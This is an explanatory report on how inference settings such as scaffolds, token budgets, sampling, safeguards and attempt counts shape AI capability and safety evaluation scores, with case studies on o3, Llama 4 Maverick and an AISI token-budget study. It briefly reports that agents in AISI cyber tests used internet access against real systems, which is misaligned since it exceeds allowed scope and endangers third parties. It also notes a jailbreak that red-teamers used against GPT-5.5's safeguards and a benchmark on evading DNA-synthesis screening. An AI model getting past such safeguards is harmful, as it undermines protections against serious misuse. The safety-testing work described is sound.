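# Reporting the inference configuration of AI capability and safety evaluations

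## What an inference configuration is and why scores depend on it

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or making a pathogen. Developers run these tests on their own models before release and also bring in outsiders, including government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and private groups such as Apollo Research and SecureBio, which tests for biological risks. The outsiders tend to get limited access and little time. AISI and Apollo had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

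Companies use evaluation results to decide whether to release a model and with what protections. Under Amazon's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), senior leaders review the company's safeguard tests "as part of a go/no-go decision". Governments want such results too. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported in August that the White House had settled on a voluntary framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities.

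A test score depends on the model and on how the evaluator ran the test. The inference configuration is every setting that affects what the model does during a test, apart from the test tasks and the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines "configuration" in a similar way and explains why it matters more than it used to. Evaluators once typed in a question and judged the answer. Models now use tools and work through many steps, so the equipment around them can affect their performance at far more points. Reporting practices have not yet adapted to this change. When NIST, the US standards agency, invited comments on its draft guidance *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in early 2026, it wrote that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

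### From prompt to score

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can break into a server. The evaluator gives the model a terminal on a mock network and asks it to find a password stored on one of the machines.

The evaluator first has to pick a checkpoint, which is one exact saved version of a model's weights. The checkpoint is not part of the inference configuration, but a configuration means little without it, and one product name may cover several checkpoints. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) argues that a result reported with only a model name supports claims only about how the service behaved during the test period.

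The request then opens with a system prompt, which gives standing instructions before the task itself. In some products, a router next chooses which of several models, or which reasoning effort, handles the request. Reasoning effort is a setting, such as low, high or max, that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Higher effort costs more and generally improves performance, though the improvement varies by subject. The evaluator also sets a token budget, the maximum number of tokens (word pieces) the model may read and write in one run. In one AISI cyber test that OpenAI cites, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at 100 million.

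The model writes its reply one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one according to the sampling settings. Temperature controls how often unlikely tokens come up, top-p limits the draw to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, and a seed fixes the sequence of random numbers. At temperature 0 the software takes the most likely token. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how temperature affects scores on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software issues to fix. The coding model DeepSWE-preview fixed 31.4% of them at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0. For another model, Devstral-2, lowering the temperature from 0.2 to 0 made no real difference.

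A model by itself only produces text, so to act it needs a scaffold (also called a harness), the software that gives it prompts, tools, memory and retries. When the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it in the terminal, adds the output to the conversation and prompts the model for the next step. On a long task, the conversation may outgrow what the model can read at once. Some scaffolds then use compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary so that the model can continue. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on its simulated networks with compaction than without.

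Tools are also a setting, and evaluators sometimes change them for reasons unrelated to measurement. AISI used to give agents internet access in some cyber tests because a real attacker would have it, but in a few runs the agents used it to act against real systems. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and tightened internet access before resuming them. Scores from before and after that change may not be comparable.

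Scores also depend on safeguards, which are the refusal training, filters and monitors that limit what a deployed model will do. In the autumn of 2026, SecureBio tested several variants of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra that had the same underlying checkpoint but different safeguards. One of its benchmarks asks an agent to get around the screening that DNA synthesis companies apply to orders. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early variant with the biological filters switched off refused 2.1% of these requests. An updated variant, also without the filters, refused all of them, and a variant without any biological safeguards refused none.

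Scores also depend on the serving stack, which is the hardware, numerical precision and software used to run the model. Two companies can host the same weights and deliver noticeably different abilities, for instance because one stores the weights at lower precision or allows shorter inputs. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, therefore tells evaluators to record the provider. Fixing the model version helps but does not remove all variation. Anthropic's documentation, quoted in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, warns that changes in serving can cause "minor differences in observable behavior" even when the weights do not change.

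The run ends when the model submits a password or exhausts its budget. A run is one complete attempt by a model at one task, from first prompt to final submission. The evaluator also chooses how many runs to make and a scoring rule, which determines what counts as a success and how to combine the runs. Checking a password is easy, but other cases require a decision, such as how to treat refusals. SecureBio's headline figure for GPT-6.2 Astra on a virology test, about 61%, excludes questions the model refused. It therefore describes the model's knowledge, and SecureBio cautions that it does not describe the help a user would get from the released product.

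### How many attempts count

Take a task that a model solves in 20% of runs. If one run counts, the model scores 20%, which evaluators call pass@1. Now give it five runs and let a single success be enough. Each run fails with probability 0.8, so five independent runs all fail with probability 0.8^5, or about 33%. The score, pass@5, is the remaining 67%. In general pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent runs succeeds, and for a task with success probability p:

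pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A stricter rule, pass^k, requires all k runs to succeed. The same model on the same task then scores 0.2^5, or 0.03%. An attacker who can keep trying cares about the score under the looser rule, while a business that needs the job done every time should look at pass^k.

Evaluators have to estimate p. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) gave the standard method, which is to make n runs, count the c successes, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain at least one success. If a model succeeds in 2 of 10 runs, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five runs contain no success, so the estimate is 78%. Putting the observed 20% straight into the formula would give 67%. That shortcut is too low on average, because a count that is too low by chance lowers the result more than a count that is too high by the same amount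 raises it.

The formula also applies to one task at a time. Two models can both average 20% on a benchmark but differ in pass@5. If one has a 20% chance of solving each task on any run, its pass@5 is 67%. If the other always solves the same 20% of tasks and never solves the rest, its pass@5 is still 20%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, therefore compute pass@k for each task before averaging. On one of the two scaffolds that Bjarnason and colleagues used, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4% and a measured pass@5 of 52.9%. Applying the formula to the average pass@1 would have predicted about 88%.

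The five runs may also not be independent. If the serving stack returned identical output every time, all five would succeed or fail together and pass@5 would stay at 20%. A scaffold that carries notes from a failed run into the next could raise pass@5 above 67%. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticizes a cruder mistake, treating the test cases applied to a single piece of code as separate attempts.

Even a correctly calculated pass@k may overstate what a user gets, because it gives credit for a right answer whether or not anyone can tell which answer is right. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) explains that the real success rate can equal pass@k only if the method of choosing among the answers always finds a correct one when there is one, and is otherwise lower. A hacker can immediately check whether a password works, but a novice with five conflicting answers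 to a virology question, one of them correct, has no such check. Picking one at random would give the novice the right answer 20% of the time, the same rate as a single run.

### Repeating, reproducing and comparing

A team that repeats an evaluation with the same setup can get a different score. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models on two scaffolds at two temperatures, evaluating each combination ten times. The best and worst scores for the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores varied even at temperature 0, because parallel computation and rounding still introduce small differences. Runs of the same task typically diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then went on to different solutions. A gain of two or three points between single evaluations may therefore be noise.

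To reproduce a result, another team works from the first team's description, but definitions of the term vary. ACM, the main professional society for computing, uses "reproduced" for "different team, same experimental setup". It swapped the meanings of "reproduced" and "replicated" in 2020, according to its *New Changes to Badging Terminology*, so older papers may use them the other way round. The US National Academies' definition, quoted in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), requires consistent results with the "same data and methods" and does not mention who does the work.

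These definitions fit commercial models poorly. ACM's full wording requires the same measuring system and the same operating conditions, but *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) points out that a company may have changed the model since the original study. Safeguards also change over time. SecureBio now reruns a set of biology prompts at regular intervals, and its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that one Anthropic model's score for answering the harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57% between early October and early November 2026. A second team could get 57% without making a mistake, just by testing later, which is a good reason to record the test date.

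To compare how different models perform, a team needs to hold the inference configuration equal across them, but it is not always obvious what that involves.

### Three claims a score may support

OpenAI sorts the claims that evaluators make into three kinds and recommends a different setup for each. (It leaves aside how to test whether models tend to misbehave of their own accord, and calls for more work on how the choice of harness affects such tests.)

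Some evaluations are meant to measure the best performance a model can give on a task. Drawing out that performance is called elicitation. The evaluator should use the strongest scaffold, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have, and report all of them along with the time and cost. If scores are still rising when the budget runs out, the result is a lower bound on the model's capability. OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of a success where repeated attempts are possible. If each run costs $100 and the model succeeds 20% of the time, one success takes five runs on average and costs $500, which a serious attacker might be willing to pay.

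Other evaluations compare two models. For these, OpenAI would fix the tasks, the scoring and the budget, and use either one shared scaffold or a small set chosen in advance. The government network's guide is somewhat looser. It calls for identical scoring in every case, but allows prompts and settings to vary if the aim is to measure each model's best performance.

Comparing two models on the same scaffold can still be unfair if one of them was trained with it. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2 were practically tied, at 34.4% and 34.9%, on R2E-Gym, the scaffold DeepSWE-preview's developers had used to train it. On a simpler scaffold, nano-agent, Devstral-2 scored 63.5% and DeepSWE-preview 31.4%. The same problem could arise with OpenAI's proposal to use its own coding tool, Codex CLI, as a common scaffold for comparing coding agents from different companies.

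The number of attempts can also change the result of a comparison between models. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model with a version of it trained further on business tasks. The retrained version was clearly ahead at pass@1. At pass@5 the gap was no longer statistically significant, and at pass@20 it had almost vanished, which suggests that the training mostly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes do.

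The remaining kind of claim is that safeguards hold. To test it, the evaluator should leave the safeguards on and mount the strongest attack that the relevant adversary credibly could within a stated budget. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, its experts found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the protections, and then used Codex to build a scaffold that inserted it throughout a conversation. A test with plain prompts would have supported only a much narrower claim. OpenAI adds that too generous an attack budget can make a problem look more likely or more severe than it is.

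A refusal is therefore the outcome of interest in a test of safeguards, but in a test of capability it hides what the evaluator is trying to measure. On the DNA-screening benchmark, every GPT-6.2 Astra variant with production safeguards refused every request, while SecureBio reported that the variant without biological safeguards scored 69.8%. Someone who read the refusals as a capability result would wrongly conclude that the model could not do the task at all.

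## OpenAI's o3 and Meta's Llama 4: announced scores and released models

An announced score may not describe the released model of the same name, although readers usually assume it does. OpenAI announced results for its reasoning model o3 four months before it released a changed version, and Meta promoted Llama 4 Maverick with a score from a variant other than the one it released.

### o3 on ARC-AGI

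OpenAI presented o3 on December 20, 2024. One of its main results came from ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles meant to test whether a model can adapt to unfamiliar tasks. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, ran o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles at two levels of compute that OpenAI chose. The model scored 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

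The higher level used about 172 times as much compute as the lower one, 5.7 billion tokens against 33.5 million. Both levels averaged roughly 56,000 tokens per sample, so the extra compute apparently went into more attempts rather than longer ones. ARC Prize did not explain how it got one submitted answer from 1,024 samples, so readers cannot tell how the 87.5% relates to the model's success rate on a single run.

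ARC Prize now lists costs of $26 and $4,560 per puzzle for the two levels, but these are later estimates, because OpenAI had not set a price for o3 in December 2024. The programmer and blogger Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted the original figures. A further run on 400 public puzzles at the lower level cost $6,677, or about $17 each, and ARC Prize gave no cost for the higher level. It has since recalculated using the prices of other OpenAI models and now puts the same 400-puzzle run at $66,772, so token counts are a more reliable record of compute than dollar costs.

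OpenAI released o3 on April 16, 2025, and ARC Prize tested it on the same set of 100 puzzles. The released model scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). At high effort it returned answers to only 37 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, close to the December result, but earlier answers were more often correct and the unanswered puzzles tended to be harder. Counting the unanswered puzzles as wrong would have given a score of about 30%. ARC Prize left the high-effort result off its leaderboard.

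The two rounds of tests are easy to confuse because both use the labels "low" and "high". ARC Prize's labels for the December configurations, "low compute" and "high compute", refer to the number of samples, while "low" and "high" in April referred to reasoning effort. The scores for o3 at "low", 76% in December and 41% in April, therefore come from different settings as well as different models.

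### o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard, original mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI built with funding from OpenAI. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3, and had verbally agreed not to train on them.

At the December launch, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that existing models solved less than 2% of the problems and that o3 solved over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". (Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while it answers.) Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April and measured about 10%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. OpenAI's published December results had also included a lower score, in line with Epoch AI's.

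Epoch AI did not take part in OpenAI's runs, so it could only suggest reasons for the gap, which it lists in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The evidence on the ARC-AGI gap is firmer because OpenAI told ARC Prize how the two models differed.

| Possible cause | ARC-AGI-1: 75.7% and 87.5%, later 41% and 53% | FrontierMath: over 25%, later about 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Established: OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 is a different model | Established by the same confirmation |
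| Compute | Established: the released o3 does not offer the December level | Chen called the settings aggressive but gave no amount |
| Scaffold | Unknown | Possible: OpenAI may have used a more powerful one |
| Task subset | Ruled out: the same set of 100 puzzles | Possible: 180 problems against Epoch AI's 290 |
| Training on the benchmark | Established: OpenAI trained the December model on 75% of the public training puzzles, and did not train the released one on them directly | No evidence of it |

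"Established" means only that the difference existed. Nobody has published a test that shows how much each difference mattered, such as running the December model with the released model's compute. OpenAI also tuned the released model for chat and product use. According to Candid.Technology, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the changes made the model "more cost efficient" and more useful in general, and that benchmark results might differ as a result.

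Epoch AI's token limit may account for part of the FrontierMath gap. In November 2025, Epoch raised the limit tenfold, to a million tokens per problem, because models were increasingly reaching it. That implies a limit of about 100,000 tokens when it tested o3, so the 10% score may understate what the released model could do with more tokens.

In December, ARC Prize disclosed how many samples and tokens o3 used and that it had been trained on ARC puzzles, which was more than most announcements offered at the time. Readers could not have known that OpenAI would later release a different model under the same name. ARC Prize now calls the December model "o3-preview". Using a checkpoint name like this from the start would have prevented the confusion.

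Chen warned listeners that the FrontierMath score took an unusual amount of compute, but didn't give the token budget, the number of attempts or the scaffold. The total token budget per problem, counting all attempts, would have been the most useful detail to add, because anyone could then have checked whether the product on sale allowed as many tokens. None of this shows an intent to mislead. OpenAI was describing an unfinished model, and it confirmed the differences between the two versions when it released the finished one.

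### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta wrote that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard now called Arena. Visitors to the site see replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The leaderboard uses the Bradley-Terry model to convert these votes into scores, and the difference between two scores predicts how often one model beats the other. A model with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of votes.

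The score put Maverick second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison reported the ranking, then added a correction because he had missed that the score belonged to another version. Since a specialist overlooked the phrase on launch day, most readers probably did too.

After users raised questions, Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The Decoder (2025) reported that this version wrote longer replies than usual, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. Meta had customized it to appeal to human voters, much as Intel once tuned a compiler to a processor benchmark whose organizers then invalidated the results. Willison (2025) quoted a statement from Arena that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customized. Arena then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s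 plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Meta had not broken an explicit rule. The German news site heise online headlined its story *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, but noted that Arena did not forbid customized models and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental". Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president for generative AI, denied that the company had trained Llama 4 on benchmarks. According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. That is a serious charge from an insider, but the documents from April 2025 show only incomplete disclosure.

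Meta named the experimental version in its announcement and, a few lines later, invited readers to download Maverick. The announcement did not explain how the two versions differed or how the downloadable one would rank. One more field stating whether the tested checkpoint was the released one would have been enough. MLPerf, a benchmark for machine-learning hardware, has a similar field in its availability categories.

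### Private testing on the leaderboard

Meta had tried many more versions on Arena than the public knew about. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 anonymous Meta models in the run-up to Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for vision. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard. Arena gave developers the results in private, and they could publish the best one and withdraw the rest. (Several of the authors work at Cohere, whose models also compete there.)

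The practice raises scores even if the versions are all equally good. Each score is based on a limited number of votes, so it includes some luck, and the highest of several scores is likely to be a lucky one. If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of 10 is on average about 1.5σ above the mean, and the best of 20 about 1.9σ.

How much this matters depends on σ, and the paper's evidence on σ is weak. One passage gives a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points for 20 versions, which would imply standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points. The paper also reports a real test in which two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

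Arena replied that the paper's simulation used an arbitrary spread. It estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrived. It added that the identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error, that any developer could test privately if there was capacity, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024.

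Arena is probably right about the simulation. Its point about margins of error is less convincing, since a developer who publishes the higher of two scores benefits from the noise. The 11 points also reflect only luck. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical critique that makes the same case, uses simulations of identical submissions, but a developer testing 27 versions would normally make them different. The best version's score would then be largely genuine, but it would mislead people if the developer released another version. Luck of the size Arena describes would move a model a few places and could hardly explain a fall from 2nd to 32nd.

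### What the organizations disclose in 2026

Arena's rules now address the Maverick problem. A developer that wants a leaderboard score before public release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. An older version, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* with amendments from mid-2025, had no such requirement.

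Arena also labels a score preliminary if it collected the votes before the model's release, and keeps the label until enough new votes come in. It did not adopt the main proposals of Singh and colleagues, which were to publish every private result and to cap the number of private versions, for example at three. Developers may still test several versions without revealing how many. They may also choose the system prompt, so the same checkpoint could behave differently on Arena than elsewhere.

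OpenAI now attaches a general warning to its launch scores. According to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), the company wrote that "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort" on the page announcing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and added footnotes on individual benchmarks. The warning alone does not show which effort level produced each score. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card, OpenAI's technical report on the model, did not give the number of questions in an internal test of how often Astra makes things up.

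OpenAI also changed several scores after publishing them. It raised the result of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on its internal version of the hacking benchmark ExploitBench from 5.5% to 11.5%. It then said it might change the figure back, because the higher one came from a reasoning level that customers cannot buy. The same problem had arisen with o3, but here the unavailable setting raised the score of the older model, not the one OpenAI was launching.

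ARC Prize now publishes the scaffold, reasoning effort and cost next to each score. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a newer, interactive benchmark, at max effort with the standard scaffold, for $26,000. With a scaffold that preserves the model's reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9% at high effort for $19,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Many news reports nevertheless compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard scaffold. The technology site TNW later acknowledged making the same comparison in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

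Epoch AI publishes its full prompt, token limits, code and a log of changes. In June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problem set, it corrected or removed the faulty problems, and it lists the new results separately in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. FrontierMath scores therefore now need to be reported with the benchmark version as well as the model version.

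## Token budgets: the UK AI Security Institute's seven-benchmark study

Epoch AI raised its FrontierMath token limit because models kept reaching it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study by a team at AISI, later measured how much scores change when an evaluator raises the limit. It also examined how 61 earlier papers, system cards and leaderboards ran their benchmarks. Of these, 42 gave no token budget and 34 did not state the number of runs per task.

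### Design of the study

The main experiment covered three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model attempted five benchmarks: TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software), HealthBench (medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors), Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions from many academic fields) and FrontierMath. The team had only the 12 public FrontierMath problems, but used 86 to 100 tasks from each of the other benchmarks.

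Every model used the same simple ReAct scaffold, in which the model reasons, calls a tool if the benchmark provides any, reads the result and repeats. Each run could use up to 5 million tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro and 10 million on the other benchmarks, counting everything the model read and wrote. Compaction began whenever the conversation passed 130,000 tokens.

A model could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half the runs, it received what the paper calls "oracle feedback" after each submission, which showed whether the answer was right or, on HealthBench, how many points it earned. In the other half, it received only confirmation that the system had saved its answer. Each model ran five times per task in each condition.

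The study also includes results that AISI had already collected on two cyber tests, using a partly different set of models. One test has 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model breaks into a system to find a hidden string, and its cap is 50 million tokens. The other, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a corporate network and has a cap of 100 million tokens. In all the cyber runs, the model received feedback on whether it had succeeded.

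### The cumulative curve

Instead of a single score, the study reports a cumulative curve, which gives the share of runs that have solved their task by the time they have used t tokens:

S(t) = (number of runs with a correct answer within t tokens) / (number of all runs)

On HealthBench, which awards partial credit, each run contributes its best score from the point at which it reaches it.

Suppose a model makes five runs at one task, each capped at 10 million tokens. Three succeed, after 2, 3 and 8 million tokens, and two fail. The curve stays at 0% until 2 million tokens, then steps up to 20%, to 40% at 3 million and to 60% at 8 million. An evaluator who stopped every run at 1 million tokens would report a success rate of 0%.

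To judge whether a curve has flattened, the study measures its remaining growth at the cap:

g = [S(cap) − S(cap/2)] / log₁₀(2)

The numerator is the gain from the last doubling of the budget. Dividing it by log₁₀(2), about 0.3, gives g, the gain per tenfold increase. In the example, the last doubling adds 20 points, so g is about 66 points. The study counts a curve as flat if g is below 1 point.

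A few late successes can push a curve over that threshold. On TerminalBench, where one model has 430 runs in each feedback condition, two successes in the second half of the budget are enough. On FrontierMath, with 60 runs, a single late success gives a g of 5.5 points.

The lower end of the curve has a different weakness, because it comes from runs that had the full budget. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, notes in a review of capability metrics that an agent's strategy may depend on how long it expects to work. A model told it had only 1 million tokens might submit sooner and score higher than the curve shows. The gain from a larger budget would then be smaller than it looks, though METR says the size of this effect in practice is unclear.

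### Gains beyond the usual budgets

McFadyen and colleagues worked out a typical published budget for each benchmark and compared the score at that budget with the score at their own cap. The ± figures show the spread across models. The last column gives each gain divided by the size of the budget increase, so that gains can be compared across benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Study's cap | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
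|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the spread across models is nearly as large as the average gain, so some models benefited a great deal and others hardly at all. The FrontierMath result is also fragile because it rests on 12 problems. Each is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is about one and a half extra problems solved.

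The small gain on TerminalBench is misleading because the study raised the budget only 37% above the top of the typical range. Scores rose more per tenfold increase in budget on TerminalBench than on Humanity's Last Exam, and all six models were still improving at the cap. The starting budget of 7.3 million tokens was also generous. TerminalBench sets time limits, which the team converted to tokens using its own runs, and 7.3 million corresponds to the longest limit, 3.3 hours. The median limit is 15 minutes. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary from July 2026, starts from 1 million tokens and reports that going to 10 million raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

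HealthBench really does seem insensitive to the budget, at least with this scaffold. Its budget grew more than 600-fold and the score barely moved.

A curve can also flatten because runs end early. The scaffold stopped a run when a separate model judged that at least three submissions in a row were equivalent. Without feedback, this rule ended over 90% of runs on every benchmark except TerminalBench, where it ended about two-thirds. Most runs therefore never used up their tokens. The paper concludes that models usually settle on an answer after a few distinct attempts. That is plausible, but a scaffold that was better at getting models to try something new might have led to further gains.

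### What feedback added

Letting models submit more than once raised scores on all five benchmarks. The gains ranged from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. Oracle feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmitting added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmitting added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Feedback made no statistically significant difference to eventual success on the other three benchmarks.

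A hacker gets such feedback, but someone asking a model an expert-level question usually does not, so the results without feedback are more realistic for that user. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget raised scores by 8.3 points without feedback, compared with 15.5 points with it.

Even 8.3 points may be too high, because the study counts a run as solved if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong answer. Pass@k has the same problem. When the team counted only the first or last submission, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then made it worse, and did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

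### One long run or several short ones

An evaluator with 10 million tokens can use them serially in one long run or in parallel across ten runs of 1 million each. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two by cutting their existing runs short and calculating pass@k for the same total budget. At the full cap, ten short runs beat one long run by 28 points on HealthBench, 19 on Humanity's Last Exam, 6 on TerminalBench, and 3 on both FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro.

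The HealthBench figure probably overstates the benefit. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, graded the answers, and the team checked its scores against those of two stronger models. Where those two agreed, its score differed from theirs by more than 0.2 out of 1 on about a third of answers. The paper argues that these errors cancel out because they go in both directions. They would in a plain average, but the study credits the best of ten runs, which favors errors that raise the score, much as publishing the best of several Arena scores does. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same grader accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers, so the 19-point gain there is more trustworthy.

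Splitting the budget helps only if each run is still long enough. Ten runs overtook one at a total of about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench and 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam, but only at 5 to 10 million on TerminalBench and 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues suggest in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that this is because successful runs at any given task tend to need similar numbers of tokens. If a task takes about 5 million tokens, ten runs of 1 million will nearly all fail.

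With very large budgets, a single run eventually becomes wasteful. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents 100 million tokens per session on open-ended problems such as speeding up code for graphics chips. They rated the best solution so far on an Elo scale, like Arena's.

As a baseline, making independent attempts and keeping the best gains 400 Elo points for every tenfold increase in tokens. This is because each of eleven attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the best of ten beats the remaining one with odds of 10 to 1, which equals 400 points. Within a session, several of the agents initially gained faster than this, but all of them eventually fell behind it. On one packing problem, three sessions sharing 100 million tokens beat a single long session by 264 points, which implies winning about 82% of comparisons. They beat ten short sessions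 by 355 points, or about 89%.

A report therefore needs to give the total number of tokens, how many runs shared them, and how the evaluator chose among the results.

### How a small budget hides progress

Newer models usually scored higher at the full budget. McFadyen and colleagues broke this progress down on the five main benchmarks and the capture-the-flag tasks. Newer models solved a larger share of tasks on all six, solved them more consistently on all but HealthBench, and used fewer tokens per solved task on only four.

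A small token budget can show that newer models complete tasks using fewer tokens, but it misses much of their improvement, which is on hard tasks that take long runs. The budget ends those runs before they succeed. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises with the time a skilled human would take on the task, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first.

The token budget affects estimates of how fast AI is advancing. AISI tracks a "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For one recent model, the horizon on cyber tasks rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI puts the current frontier at roughly 14 hours with 50 million tokens, compared with 2 hours with 2.5 million.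 The 14-hour figure may be an extrapolation, because AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published a few months earlier, gives the length of the longest task in the set as 12 hours.

AISI has nevertheless used the limit of 2.5 million tokens to track the trend, while acknowledging that the limit understates what models can do. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. A low limit is a sensible way to keep a test useful for comparisons, but failing under it is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

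AISI holds that newer models also gain more from each extra token. But *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, found no consistent trend in the gain per token. It did find that models have become able to benefit from larger token budgets over time, although performance always levels off eventually. McFadyen and colleagues' data fit AISI's view on FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the capture-the-flag tasks, but show little or no increase in the gain per token on the other three benchmarks.

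### The cyber range and the cost of a success

The Last Ones has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours in total. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model completed an average of 22 steps with 100 million tokens, finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs, and was still improving when the budget ran out. The 59% improvement between 10 and 100 million tokens that OpenAI cites also comes from AISI's range tests, but OpenAI does not say whether it means percentage points or a relative increase.

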